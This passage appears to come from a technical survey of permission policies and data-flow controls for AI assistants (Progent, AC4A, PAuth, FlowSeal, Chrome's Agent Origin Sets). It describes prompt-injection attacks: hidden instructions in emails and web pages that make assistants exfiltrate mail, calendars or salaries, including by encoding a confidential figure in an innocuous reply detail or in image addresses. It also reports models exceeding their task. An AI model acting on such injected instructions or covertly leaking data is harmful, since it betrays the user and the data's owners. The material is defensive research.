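Finer limits need a policy that covers arguments, and Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, is a language for writing one. Software outside the model compares each tool call with the policy before anything runs. Sharma and colleagues illustrate what such languages can express with a rule that no agent may email outside domains without a manager's approval. In ordinary notation, a rule for Dana's errand might be:

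allow send_mail if recipient = orders@supplier.example and attachments = none

The check needs only the tool's name, the arguments and the policy, so the wording of a hidden instruction can't influence it.

A Progent policy can change while the assistant works. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, the system narrows an agent's policy automatically but expands it only with approval. This makes sense because a mistaken narrowing causes some delay, while a mistaken expansion could expose data. After the reply to the supplier has gone out, the system could automatically withdraw the assistant's permission to send. If the assistant needed the correspondence from March, it would have to wait for approval.

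Ji and colleagues object that most systems of this kind, including Progent, handle a narrow range of attacks and often consider only individual interactions between an agent and a tool. For example, one rule may let Dana's assistant read her calendar, and another may let it write to the supplier. Both rules are reasonable, but neither stops the assistant from copying the calendar into the message. Preventing this requires tracking where data came from, as the systems FIDES and CaMeL do.

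### Resources arranged in trees

A rule about arguments works well when one argument identifies the resource, like a recipient's address. Calendars and bank records are harder, since a single call can return a day or a decade. In Sharma and Grossman's framework, AC4A, each application arranges its resources in a tree, and every permission pairs a place in the tree with an action. Permission to read Dana's calendar for the Thursday in question would be:

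Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15), read

In a tree of dates, permission for all of October would include every day in that month. A question mark covers every value at its level, so Year(?)::Month(January) means January of any year. A credit-card company could use a different kind of tree to let an agent read only the five most recent transactions.

Permissions can also limit which actions an assistant can take. A calendar can separate "create" permission from "write" permission, which includes changing and deleting events. An assistant with only "create" permission could add the delivery to Dana's calendar but could not cancel a meeting to make room for it.

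When the assistant makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs. For each action, AC4A subtracts the permissions the assistant already has from those the call needs. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Suppose a call would return appointments for 15 and 16 October, but the assistant may read only the 15th. The subtraction leaves the 16th, so AC4A refuses the call. It would still refuse if the assistant had permission to write to the 16th, because it checks each action separately.

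Each application supplies its own subtraction function, which may err on the side of caution by subtracting too little. AC4A then refuses a call that it could have allowed. If the function subtracts too much, the assistant gets access that nobody approved.

AC4A also applies to assistants that work through a browser. An assistant that opens a web calendar to check one appointment ordinarily sees everything else on the page. The application links parts of the page to the same tree it uses for direct calls, and AC4A permits access only to the approved parts. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the framework with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. These examples show that one set of permissions can cover both kinds of interface, but two are too few to show how often the permissions would interfere with ordinary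 work.

The framework also depends on applications to link calls and pages to the right resources. Even with correct links, the assistant can learn about data it has no permission to read. For example, if an event on Dana's calendar for this week is labeled "weekly", the assistant can infer that the event is probably on next week's calendar too.

### Who writes the policy

AC4A leaves the choice of permissions to whoever grants them. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a test of authorization for individual tasks, the permitted actions and resources come from a reviewed list that the model can't write or expand. This is a clean way to test enforcement, but Dana's company couldn't review a new list before each of her requests. An expert could avoid that work by writing a fixed policy, but couldn't anticipate everything she would ask for.

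A language model can write a policy for each request in seconds, but it may make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions. Sharma and colleagues designed their system, PAuth, to limit both risks. The user signs the text of her task, and each connected service receives a copy. Suppose she wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit-card balance from her Chase account if the balance is above $1,000. A model at Chase translates her request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then checks the program's grammar and, without running it, extracts the parts that affect the transfer. The resulting rule requires that the money go to the Citi account, that the balance exceed $1,000, and that the amount be a quarter of the balance.

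Chase can't rely on the assistant to report the balance truthfully, so Citi signs the balance and a record of the request for it. If Citi reports $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. It refers back to the user any payment of $301 or any payment to a different account. The detailed permissions that Lodderstedt and colleagues standardized could not have specified $300 at the start, because nobody knew the balance yet.

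Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. AgentDojo has simulated tools, data and user tasks for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Sharma and colleagues added a few shopping tasks, bringing the total to 100, and included 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition.

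PAuth stopped all 634 calls, meaning it asked the user about them. It also let all 100 tasks run without interruption, but only after the researchers had rewritten the unclear ones. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 required the user's approval. In one of these, the user wanted to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack, and the assistant had to identify those channels from a message.

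The result for the original wording is probably the better guide to office use, where people tend to write as Dana does. Her errand also raises a problem that bank transfers don't. PAuth treats text from a model as unpredictable, so no concrete value can match it, and Dana would have to approve the body of the reply to the supplier even if the recipient was correct. PAuth also reduces privacy, because every connected service sees the full text of the task, including details meant for only one of them.

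Still, PAuth shows how a model can safely help write the policy. The translating model sees the user's task and the tool descriptions, but no web pages or emails, so an instruction in the supplier's message can't reach it. Its mistakes will probably lead to unnecessary questions, because a faulty rule would let an attacker's call through only if the two happened to match. The protection is weaker if Dana pastes part of a stranger's email into her request, or if someone has tampered with a tool's description. A model can therefore reasonably draft the policy if it works only from trusted text and software keeps the draft within what Dana and the assistant's grant allow. The assistant must not be able to widen the policy on its own after it has read the email.

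Some systems adjust an assistant's permissions during the task. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) restricts the tools available at each step. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic least privilege", in which the assistant's owner sets a small baseline of permissions that the assistant always has and a wider envelope within which it may request more. The organisation's security staff specify combinations of permissions that the assistant must never have. A separate program issues extra permissions as temporary leases, which draw on a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions use more of the budget per minute, and the assistant can see how much each option would use and give permissions back early.

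In one worked example, a coding assistant has to fix a failing build. Read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access costs 12. The assistant reads for six minutes, then requests write access. Because repeated requests raise the price, it now pays 14 units a minute. It gives up all access six minutes later, having spent 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240.

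In a second example, an injected instruction makes the assistant collect private code and try to publish it. The assistant gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget runs out, but the ceiling prevents it from publishing anything. The budget alone would not have been enough, because data can leave within seconds. These figures come from a simulation with illustrative prices, so they help explain the proposal but are not evidence that real assistants would respond to the prices.

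### What the limits cost

A system's design affects how much legitimate work it blocks. Ji and colleagues compared their system, SEAgent, with IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool and has a language model plan the work. On tasks with several tools, IsolateGPT reduced task success by up to 34% and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases. SEAgent, which uses security labels for tools and rules about the paths between them, completed about as many tasks as an unprotected assistant and stopped every attack in its benchmarks, which included AgentDojo. But Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it, and Yang and colleagues found that models often exceed their task after a simple server error.

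Users complain when a policy is too narrow but seldom notice when it is too broad, as with the permission lists for Windows agents. An administrator who responds only to complaints will gradually widen the policy, so the company also needs to look for permissions that no task has used.

The software adds little delay or expense. MiniScope adds a delay of a few percent, and PAuth's translation costs each participating service between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in model fees. Waiting for a person's approval takes much longer. If Dana leaves for lunch while her assistant waits for permission to read the correspondence from March, the supplier gets his answer an hour late.

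When a service offers only broad scopes, a company can put a gateway between the assistant and the service, as MiniScope does. The gateway holds the broad token and forwards only the calls that the policy allows. Sharma and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for websites that don't adopt PAuth. An attacker who broke into the gateway could still do anything the token permits. The arrangement also fails if the assistant can reach the service another way, for example through a tool that has kept an old token.

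### A policy for Dana's errand

Suppose Dana has the supplier's email open when she makes her request. The application can take the thread number from her screen and the supplier's address from her contacts, without asking the model for either. The policy could then be:

```
allow  read thread    thread 8812
allow  read calendar  15 October 2026, busy times only
allow  send mail      to orders@supplier.example, in thread 8812,
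                      no attachments, one message
refuse everything else
expire after the reply, or after 30 minutes
```

If Dana's mail service offers only a general permission to send, a gateway would have to enforce the limits on the recipient and the number of messages. A hidden instruction in the email could still affect the wording of the reply, but the assistant could not open the salary folder, search her other mail or write to a third party.

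After the assistant sends the reply, Dana types, "Let Priya in the warehouse know it's moved to Thursday." The policy blocks this because Priya isn't the supplier and the assistant has already sent its one message. Yet the request is reasonable, and Dana could write to Priya herself.

Allowing messages to any colleague would fix the problem, but an instruction in the supplier's email could then make the assistant send colleagues false information in Dana's name. It would be safer to treat her new sentence as a new task and write a second policy from it, with Priya's address from the staff directory and permission for one message. Dana would have to answer a question only if there were two Priyas. If the request to tell the warehouse had come from the supplier's email and not from Dana, the same message to Priya would need Dana's approval.

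## Information that other people will see

The policy for Dana's delivery errand keeps the salary folder closed, but some tasks need restricted material. Suppose the supplier offers to rent her company one of his drivers and asks whether his price is competitive. Dana asks her assistant to draft a reply. It reads his email and looks up what the company's own drivers cost in the salary folder. In the draft, it thanks the supplier and mentions that the company pays its newest driver €34,000 a year.

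Dana is allowed to read both the email and the folder, so permission-filtered retrieval adds both to the model's context. The supplier is allowed to read only the email. If Dana sends the draft without noticing that it includes her colleague's salary, the supplier learns something that neither she nor the folder's owner meant to tell him. This can happen without an attacker or a faulty access list, because the system checks only the permissions of the person requesting the text, not those of the person receiving it.

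### Checking everyone who will see the answer

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose a stricter rule in *Position*. They would let content into the model's context only if every participant in the interaction is allowed to read it. For an email, the participants are the sender and all recipients, including anyone copied in. For a shared document, they are everyone who can open it.

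If R is the set of people who will see the output, and A(d) is the access list of document d, the rule is:

d may enter the context only if R ⊆ A(d)

The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in R is also in A(d). Suppose that Dana, her colleague Priya in the warehouse, and the supplier have access to these documents:

| Document | Dana | Priya | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
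| Warehouse schedule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salary folder | Yes | No | No |

For a message to Priya and the supplier, the assistant may use the intersection of what all three can read:

{terms, schedule, salaries} ∩ {terms, schedule} ∩ {terms} = {terms}

For a message to Priya alone, the assistant may use the terms and the schedule. When Dana asks a question for herself, it may use all three documents. Adding a recipient can reduce the number of documents it may use but never increase it.

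The application therefore has to identify the recipients before it retrieves anything. Dana might ask for a cost comparison for her own use and then type, "Send that to the supplier." By then the salaries are already in the model's context. To follow the rule, the application would have to start the email in a new context and retrieve again, using only documents that both Dana and the supplier may read.

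Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception. If the user reviews each draft before it goes out, the assistant may ask for her explicit consent to use a document that a recipient can't open. If the assistant sends messages by itself, it must leave the document out.

Much ordinary work depends on that exception. The supplier only wants to know whether Dana is free on Thursday, but he is on hardly any of the company's access lists and can't open her calendar. Without her consent, the rule would stop the assistant from checking it for him.

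### Why reading the draft is not enough

Dana could catch the driver's salary by reading the draft carefully. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack designed to get past a careful reader. An outsider sends the user an email containing an ordinary question and a hidden instruction for the assistant to look up a confidential business figure and encode it in an innocent-looking detail of the reply. When the user asks for a draft, the assistant retrieves the figure because she is entitled to read it. The draft looks polite and sensible, so she sends it. The outsider knows what the detail stands for and recovers the figure.

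Bhatt and colleagues give a worked illustration, which they call a demonstration. They name no model, report no trials or success rate, and didn't test whether real reviewers would become suspicious. We therefore can't tell how often the attack would work, particularly against models that now resist most injected instructions. Their claim about human review rests only on reasoning, but the reasoning is sound, because a reader who doesn't know the code would find nothing in the text to object to.

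The attack can also leak only a limited amount of information. A choice among 32 equally likely details conveys five bits (log₂ 32), enough for a whole number from 1 to 32 but far too little for a folder of salaries. An outsider who wanted more would have to use more details or exchange more messages.

Filters have trouble with this attack. Dana's manager might email her the same request, and the assistant should help him, but a detector that reads only the wording can't distinguish his request from the outsider's. A filter on outgoing text can search for account numbers or known confidential phrases, but it usually has no information about what each recipient may read. Under the participant rule, the figure never enters the context of a reply to the outsider, so the model can't encode it, whatever instructions the email contains.

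### Models trained on restricted documents

People can also learn restricted information from a model that was trained on it. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller collection, such as a company's own contracts, so that it learns the company's vocabulary and formats. The model may later repeat or paraphrase those contracts to someone who doesn't have permission to open them. Filtering the documents that the model retrieves doesn't prevent this, because the information is now in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which have no access lists.

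Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle here. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read every sensitive document in its training data. If the company trained a model on the delivery terms, the warehouse schedule and the salary folder, Dana could use it but Priya could not, even to ask about pallets. When Dana writes to an outsider who isn't cleared for any of the company's fine-tuned models, her assistant has to use a general model.

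A less drastic approach is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can change a model's behaviour. Bhatt and colleagues object that company secrets seldom appear in only one record. A pay policy might appear in hundreds of letters and reports, and they argue that a limit strong enough to cover all of them together would leave the model of little use. They don't measure how much usefulness would be lost.

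Their rule turns the choice of training data into a problem about graphs. Draw the documents on one side and the people on the other, with a line wherever somebody may read a document. A biclique is a selection from both sides in which every chosen person has a line to every chosen document. Any biclique gives a permitted combination of users and training data. The earlier example contains three that can't be made larger:

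| Who may use the model | Training documents | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Priya and the supplier | Terms | 3 |
| Dana and Priya | Terms and schedule | 4 |
| Dana | Terms, schedule and salaries | 3 |

The more people a model serves, the fewer documents it can be trained on. If an administrator chooses the users first, the software only has to keep the documents that all those users may read. If the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues suggest the biclique with the most lines, which here gives the model for Dana and Priya. Finding it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph.

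Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut in which the software takes each distinct access list, collects all the documents that everyone on the list may read, and adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It then keeps the combination with the most lines. This works well when a few access lists govern many documents, which they consider typical of large companies.

The shortcut can miss the best answer in other cases. Suppose three folders are each open to Dana, Priya and a different third person. Grouping Dana and Priya with all three folders would make six lines. But the software starts from lists of three people, and each group of three shares only one folder, so it finds three lines. Counting lines also treats all documents as equally useful, so a thousand canteen menus would outrank one repair manual. Bhatt and colleagues propose adding weights for importance in future work.

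Microsoft built an early version of this method into Copilot Tuning, a service that lets large customers fine-tune models on their own files. According to Microsoft's instructions for the preview, the person making the model first selects the security groups that will use it. The software leaves out any file those groups can't access and suggests other groups that would allow it to include more files. Only members of the selected groups can use the finished model in their agents.

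Access lists continue to change after training ends. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the service trains on a copy of the files, with permissions recorded when the copy is made. Later edits don't reach the copy, and the data loss prevention rules on the original files don't apply to it. The owner of the resulting agent can change who may use it at any time. According to Microsoft's FAQ, deleting the original data doesn't change the model.

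If Priya loses access to the warehouse schedule a month after training but stays in the model's security group, she can probably still ask the model about it. Microsoft promises in its overview that tuned agents return only information that users are authorized to access. That may be true at training but become false later. To keep it true, Priya's company would have to compare the documents' access lists with the model's security group whenever either changed, then remove users from the group or retrain the model without the affected documents.

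itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reproduces a notice in which Microsoft paused new tuning on 20 August 2026 to rebuild the service, with general availability planned from December. Agents that already used fine-tuned models continued to work, so their permissions still needed checking.

### Outsiders who question the assistant

If Dana let her assistant answer some messages by itself, the supplier could question it directly. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested what outsiders can learn this way without prompt injection. In each of its 105 main simulated scenarios, an assistant held sensitive information about one person and another person wanted it. In one, the assistant knew a man's mental-health diagnosis, and his former wife was asking. The researchers ran each scenario three times with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the assistant, and a second model judged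 how much had leaked.

One defence was to put detailed instructions in the assistant's prompt. When somebody requested information, the assistant had to check who was asking, seek consent from the person concerned, and wait for a direct reply. This worked well against outsiders who invented urgent reasons or forged consent messages.

It worked badly when the approach didn't look like a request for information. Some outsiders presented the disclosure as a contribution to shared work. Others inferred facts from what the assistant left unchanged in a document, or made the request in one channel and collected the answer in another. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked, with the results for FlowSeal, the defence that Shim and colleagues developed:

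| Outsider's approach | Consent instructions in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier forms of pressure and impersonation | 1.9–3.0% | 0–0.3% |
| Disclosure presented as shared work | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Facts inferred from what the assistant leaves unchanged | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The instructions failed because the model had to use a conversation the outsider had helped write to decide when they applied. FlowSeal moves that decision to software that intercepts every attempt to write or share something. The software records who owns each piece of protected information and which pieces the assistant has read. If the recipient isn't authorized, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so the outsider can't use the conversation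 to argue for a different result.

FlowSeal lets the assistant read a restricted record and then tries to keep the contents from getting out, whereas the participant rule keeps the record out of the context. FlowSeal is more flexible, but Shim and colleagues prove only that protected information can't reach an unauthorized recipient unless the separate model makes a mistake, and some leaks remained in their tests. They intend that model to catch coded references too, but a figure disguised as an ordinary detail of an email would be hard for it to detect.

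The separate model also makes FlowSeal usable. When the researchers replaced it with automatic refusal for every unknown recipient, the assistant failed every task that could be done without sensitive information. This result was likely in their simulation, because all recipients were unknown and nobody answered requests for authorization. With the separate model, the assistant completed 72.4% of these tasks, compared with 44.7% under the consent instructions.

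FlowSeal did much worse in another test, where the assistant should have disclosed information. The outsider had a legitimate reason to ask, and the person concerned would consent if the assistant consulted them. With FlowSeal, the assistant delivered only 32.7% of the information it should have shared, compared with 61.0–85.6% under four other defences. It also consulted the person less often, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92–1.01. A company that counted only leaks and harmless tasks would not notice that the assistant was withholding information it should share.

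These tests used models that were no longer among the strongest in September 2026. Shim and colleagues also tried the shared-work approach on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which leaked 59.2% and 61.9% of the sensitive items despite the consent instructions. Stronger models might recognise more of these approaches. A smaller trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts suggests that the problem also occurs outside simulations. In that trial, 34.7% of items leaked under a defence that asked a model to judge each disclosure, and none leaked under FlowSeal. However, the trial counted only facts that the assistant wrote word for word, so it would have missed paraphrases.

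### When the participant rule gives the wrong answer

Dana's purchasing manager is allowed to tell the supplier how many deliveries the company expects next year, because negotiating with suppliers is her job. The supplier can't open the file that contains this forecast, so the participant rule would keep it out of her assistant's reply unless she consented. Consent is a sensible remedy in her case.

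Even if the assistant asks Dana first, her approval shouldn't be enough for it to use the salary folder in a reply to the supplier. The personnel office let her read the salaries for a budget round, but it didn't give her the right to share them with outsiders. An access list records who may open a file, and permission to read it doesn't always include permission to share it.

People can join a group chat after the assistant has shared information in it. Suppose the assistant quotes the warehouse schedule in a chat with Dana and Priya, who may both read it, and Dana then adds the supplier, who may not. Before its next answer, the system can recalculate what all three may read and start a new context without the schedule or the messages that quote it. But if the chat service shows newcomers the whole history, the supplier can still scroll up and read the schedule. The service would have to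 hide the earlier messages from him or warn Dana before she adds him. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that protection must continue to work when access lists change, but they leave this to future work.

Summaries are difficult because a harmless summary can depend on sensitive records. Priya might reasonably want to know the average pay of the company's drivers, but to calculate it in a chat with her, an assistant has to read salaries she isn't allowed to see. The participant rule forbids this, however general the answer is. FlowSeal is nearly as strict, since a summary needs authorization for every record it uses.

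In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to let a model use restricted text while controlling what it writes. They found that prompts describing different permission levels shift a model's internal activity in consistent directions. They trained small adjustments along those directions, one for each permission level, and applied them as the model wrote its answers. On questions about medical, financial and personnel documents from a healthcare data set, two small models disclosed restricted information in 0–2.5% of cases, or up to one answer in 40.

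A summary can also reveal private information when combined with what the reader already knows. Suppose Priya learns that five drivers earn an average of €30,000 and, after a sixth joins, that the average is €31,000. She can then work out that the new driver earns 6 × €31,000 − 5 × €30,000 = €36,000. The personnel office can judge this risk better than a model that sees one question at a time. If the office approves, the personnel system can supply only the average, as it could for Dana, and the participant rule needs no exception.

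### What a deliberate release requires

The purchasing manager still needs a way to disclose the forecast on purpose. Approving the finished email isn't reliable, because the user in Bhatt and colleagues' example approved the message that leaked the figure. The assistant's application should tell the user which source the model is about to read, for example with a notice that the reply would use next year's forecast, which the supplier can't open. The manager would expect that notice, but a user who only wanted to confirm a meeting would wonder why her company's revenue had come up.

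FlowSeal's release request is a useful model because it names the records, the recipient, the purpose and the channel, and asks the owner of the information to decide. The manager might let the assistant send the expected number of deliveries to the supplier's address, for the contract negotiation, in one email thread. That release shouldn't allow the assistant to send the rest of the file or give the expected number of deliveries to a competing supplier next week.

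The system also has to identify whose approval counts. A company could record, next to each document's list of readers, who may disclose its contents to people outside that list. The purchasing manager could then release the forecast, but only the personnel office could release a salary. If nobody has recorded this, the safe choice is to ask the document's owner, although finding the owner of an old shared folder may take days.

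The approval has to reach the enforcing software directly, through the application the owner is signed in to. If the assistant could pass on an approval it had read in a message, an outsider could forge one, as some did in the tests by Shim and colleagues.

In the delivery example, Dana's request can authorize the release of her availability. She asked her assistant to tell the supplier whether Thursday is possible, and she is entitled to share when she is free. Her request doesn't cover whom she is meeting that day, and the errand's policy already keeps that information from the model.

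## Data moving between websites and services

An assistant built into Dana's web browser can reach her calendar, her bank and the supplier's website. Few websites publish lists of who may read what, so the participant rule is hard to apply to them. Browsers have for decades kept each website's data separate, but an assistant can carry data from one site to another without any site's code violating that separation.

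### What one site's code can read from another

A browser identifies each site by its origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in its address. For https://mail.company.example, the scheme is https and the host is mail.company.example. The port, which directs traffic to one program on the host, is 443 unless the address gives another number. The company's calendar at https://calendar.company.example has a different host, so it has a different origin.

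Suppose Dana has her mail open in one tab and the supplier's site in another. Both sites run code in her browser. The mail service recognises her by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with later requests to that service. Under the same-origin policy, the supplier's code can read the supplier's own pages but not the mail in the other tab. If the code requests her inbox in the background, the browser withholds the reply unless the mail service has allowed the supplier's origin to read it.

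The same-origin policy restricts sending data much less than reading it. A page may link to another site, display an image from it or submit a form to it, although the page's code can't read the response. Attackers exploit this in cross-site request forgery. A hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user has signed in, and the site carries out the request because it comes with the user's cookie. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code into a trusted site's page, so the browser treats the code as the site's own. Web developers spent years building defences against both attacks.

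### How an assistant crosses the boundary

A browser assistant can read a supplier's web page and then its user's email, and both texts end up in the same context. Suppose hidden text on the supplier's page tells the assistant to copy the user's latest message from her finance director into the site's contact form. The assistant opens the message with her cookie, then fills in and submits the form, all of which she could do herself. The supplier receives the message. The browser's same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading another site's data, but it doesn't block this transfer because the supplier's code never reads her mailbox.

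*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, divides a browser with an assistant into four trust zones. The first is the chat context, which holds the conversation and the assistant's working state. The second is third-party servers, which often run the language model, so whatever the assistant reads may leave the user's control. The third is the websites the user uses, each separate from the others and with its own private data. The fourth is the external network, which covers everything else, including attackers' sites and hostile documents.

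Each tool the assistant has can move data between these zones, and Trail of Bits names four kinds of unsafe transfer:

| Name | Where the data goes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | The assistant reads a page with hidden instructions |
| CTX_IN | From the user's websites into the chat | The assistant reads Dana's mail |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat back into the user's websites or browser | The assistant signs her in to an account |
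| CTX_OUT | From the chat to the external network | The assistant opens an address that contains her data |

A single transfer of data may do limited harm. Using only injected text, the researchers got an assistant to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. When they added a way to send data out, they could extract the contents of the chat. When the assistant could also access the user's websites, they could extract private data from services where she had signed in, because the browsers automatically reused her cookies for the assistant's requests. In another test, the assistant ran a web search whose personalised results revealed the user's location.

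Data sent to the user can also cause harm. One hostile page caused the assistant to sign the user in to an account the researchers controlled. She might then have entered private information, thinking the account was hers.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, and it doesn't report success rates. The tests show that several products lacked the necessary separation, but not how often an attack would work or whether a particular vendor has since fixed its browser.

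### Browsing without the user's logins

Trail of Bits' most direct remedy is to run the assistant's web tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. Dana's assistant could look up carriers' public prices there, but it would not be logged in to her accounts, so it could not read her inbox or act in her name on other sites. It also could not alter her browsing history. The assistant would have only the access that any member of the public has, rather than Dana's own permissions.

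That limit also stops the assistant from checking her calendar or using her account with a shop, which removes much of the reason for having it in her browser. She could sign in inside the separate browser when a task requires it, which takes time but lets her decide whether to give access to each account. Even without any logins, the assistant could leak the conversation. If Dana had pasted salary figures into the chat, a hostile page could try to make the assistant send them to another site.

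In the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the assistant. The browser would list every origin whose content had entered the chat, treating each file as a separate origin. The assistant could make any request while the list was empty, and requests only to the listed origin if there was one. It could make no requests if there were several, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced the model.

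This rule would have protected Dana's mail from the supplier's contact form. But it would also stop her assistant from reading the supplier's delivery dates, checking her calendar and then submitting an answer on the supplier's site. Web search would be especially awkward, because Trail of Bits would treat the results as content from several origins and allow a search only at the start of a chat. Read literally, the rule would then prevent the assistant from opening any of the results.

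### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for the Gemini assistant in Chrome lets it move data between sites but limits which sites it can use. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls these limits Agent Origin Sets. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to order the ingredients for a recipe from a grocer, for delivery on an evening when she is free. The assistant needs the recipe site, her calendar and the grocer's site, but not her mail or bank, which are open in other tabs.

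The planner, the model that reads the pages and chooses the next step, first proposes an origin, such as the grocer's. A separate gating function then checks whether that origin is relevant to Dana's task. The gate receives no web content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. If the gate approves the origin, the browser adds it to either a read-only or a read-writable set for the session. The assistant may read content from origins in either set, but may click and type only on read-writable ones. For Dana's order, the recipe and the calendar should be read-only and the grocer read-writable.

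The browser can enforce part of this by never sending the model content from an origin outside the sets, even if that content appears on an approved page. A web page may contain frames, which display content from other sites, often advertisements. Chrome hides a frame from the model unless the frame's origin is in a set. A hidden instruction in an advertisement next to the recipe would therefore never reach the model, but one in a reader's comment might if the recipe site serves comments from its own origin.

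The planner triggers another check when it tries to visit an origin outside the readable set. A model judges the origin's relevance before Chrome adds it to the set and opens the page. The same model checks the destination when a page redirects the browser by itself. Parker also describes a fixed rule under which Chrome accepts an address written by the planner only if it is known and public. The rule is there because an address can carry data. For example, a model could add the name of Dana's doctor to the end of a link, and the server would receive the name with the request.

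Dana herself can also share a page with the assistant. The planner may use the page's content, but still can't add an origin without the gate's approval. For tools outside the web, Google likewise classifies each call as a read or a write and checks whether it suits the task.

The gate is only partly protected from page content. A hostile page can't influence it directly, but hidden text can still influence what the planner proposes. For example, the text might lead the planner to suggest a fake grocer, which would look relevant to a grocery order. The gate then has to recognise the bad site from limited information.

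### The User Alignment Critic

Chrome also checks what the assistant does on approved sites. Before the browser carries out an action the planner has chosen, a second Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic evaluates whether the action serves Dana's stated goal. If the critic rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to Dana.

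The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. This protects it from instructions hidden on a page, but also leaves it with less information. Parker does not specify what the metadata includes, which matters a great deal for data leaks. If it shows only that the planner is about to type in the grocer's delivery-notes box, the critic has no reason to block the action. The critic could detect a mention of a medical appointment if it also received the words to be typed, but the planner may have written them after reading an attacker's text, so they would need filtering before the critic could safely read them.

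Google released the design in stages. The first version tracked only the read-writable set, and Parker doesn't explain how it handled sites that the assistant only needed to read. Chrome may have put those sites in the read-writable set, which would let the assistant type on them too, or it may have left reading unrestricted, which would let the assistant read Dana's other accounts.

Google released the assistant to users as "auto browse" on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the security team was tuning its defences based on real use. In August, Berschadski (2026) repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the assistant to origins relevant to its task. Neither mentions a separate read-only set of origins, so it is unclear whether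 Google has released one.

Berschadski does describe additional controls for companies. Their existing rules against moving sensitive data can also cover the assistant, for example by blocking attempts to transfer financial records to public language models. If an employee may not open or export something, her assistant may not either. This is the matching rule again, and it would let Dana's assistant copy her calendar to the grocer, because she could do that herself.

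All these limits depend on the security of the browser that enforces them. Google can fix Chrome quickly through automatic updates. Trail of Bits found that many other browsers with assistants were weeks or months behind on security patches, so an attacker might be able to take over the browser and bypass its checks.

### Which transfers remain

If both sets are in force and the gate has sorted the sites correctly, Dana's grocery order has these possible transfers:

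| From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or bank | Any site | Stopped, because the model never receives those pages |
| Grocer | Calendar | Stopped, because the calendar is read-only |
| Any approved site | A site outside the sets | Stopped, unless the gate approves the new site |
| Recipe | Grocer | Permitted, and needed for the order |
| Calendar | Grocer | Permitted, including details that the order doesn't need |

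The number of permitted transfers follows from the size of the sets. Let R be the number of sites the assistant may read, and W the number of those it may also write to. Data can move from any readable site to any other site that is writable:

possible transfers between sites = W × (R − 1)

When the assistant can read three sites and write to only one of them, it can transfer data from one site to another in 1 × 2 = 2 ways. An unrestricted assistant with access to all five of Dana's open sites could do so in 5 × 4 = 20 ways. If Chrome let the assistant both read and write to all three approved sites, there would be 3 × 2 = 6 ways, so a separate read-only set is worth having.

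The count doesn't measure how much each transfer can carry. The grocer needs to know only that Dana is free on Wednesday evening, but the assistant has permission to read her calendar and type on the grocer's site, and nothing in the sets prevents it from copying a month of appointments into the delivery notes. Any writable site can receive everything the assistant has read during the session. A calendar that returned only free and busy times would reduce this risk more than any further restriction on websites, because the appointments' names would never reach the model.

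The risk also depends on who can read what the assistant writes. Even an honest grocer's site may have public product reviews. Suppose a stranger hides instructions in a review, and the assistant follows them by posting Dana's appointments as another review. The stranger can then read the appointments without controlling any website. Chrome also asks the user to confirm some consequential actions, which might prevent the post.

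An origin is a coarse unit because it usually includes everything on a site, regardless of who wrote it or who may read it. Trail of Bits demonstrated the problem on Instagram by sending a user a malicious direct message. When the user asked the assistant to summarize the page or the latest message, it collected the names of contacts or pieces of other messages. If the assistant had a tool for using the page, it could then send this data out through Instagram's chat. The malicious message, the private data and the chat were all on one origin, so no rule about moving data between origins would have applied.

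### Images, links and approved destinations

An assistant can also send data without filling in a form. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, images that loaded automatically carried private text in their addresses. An ordinary link usually sends data only when someone clicks it, although some applications fetch linked pages in advance to show a preview.

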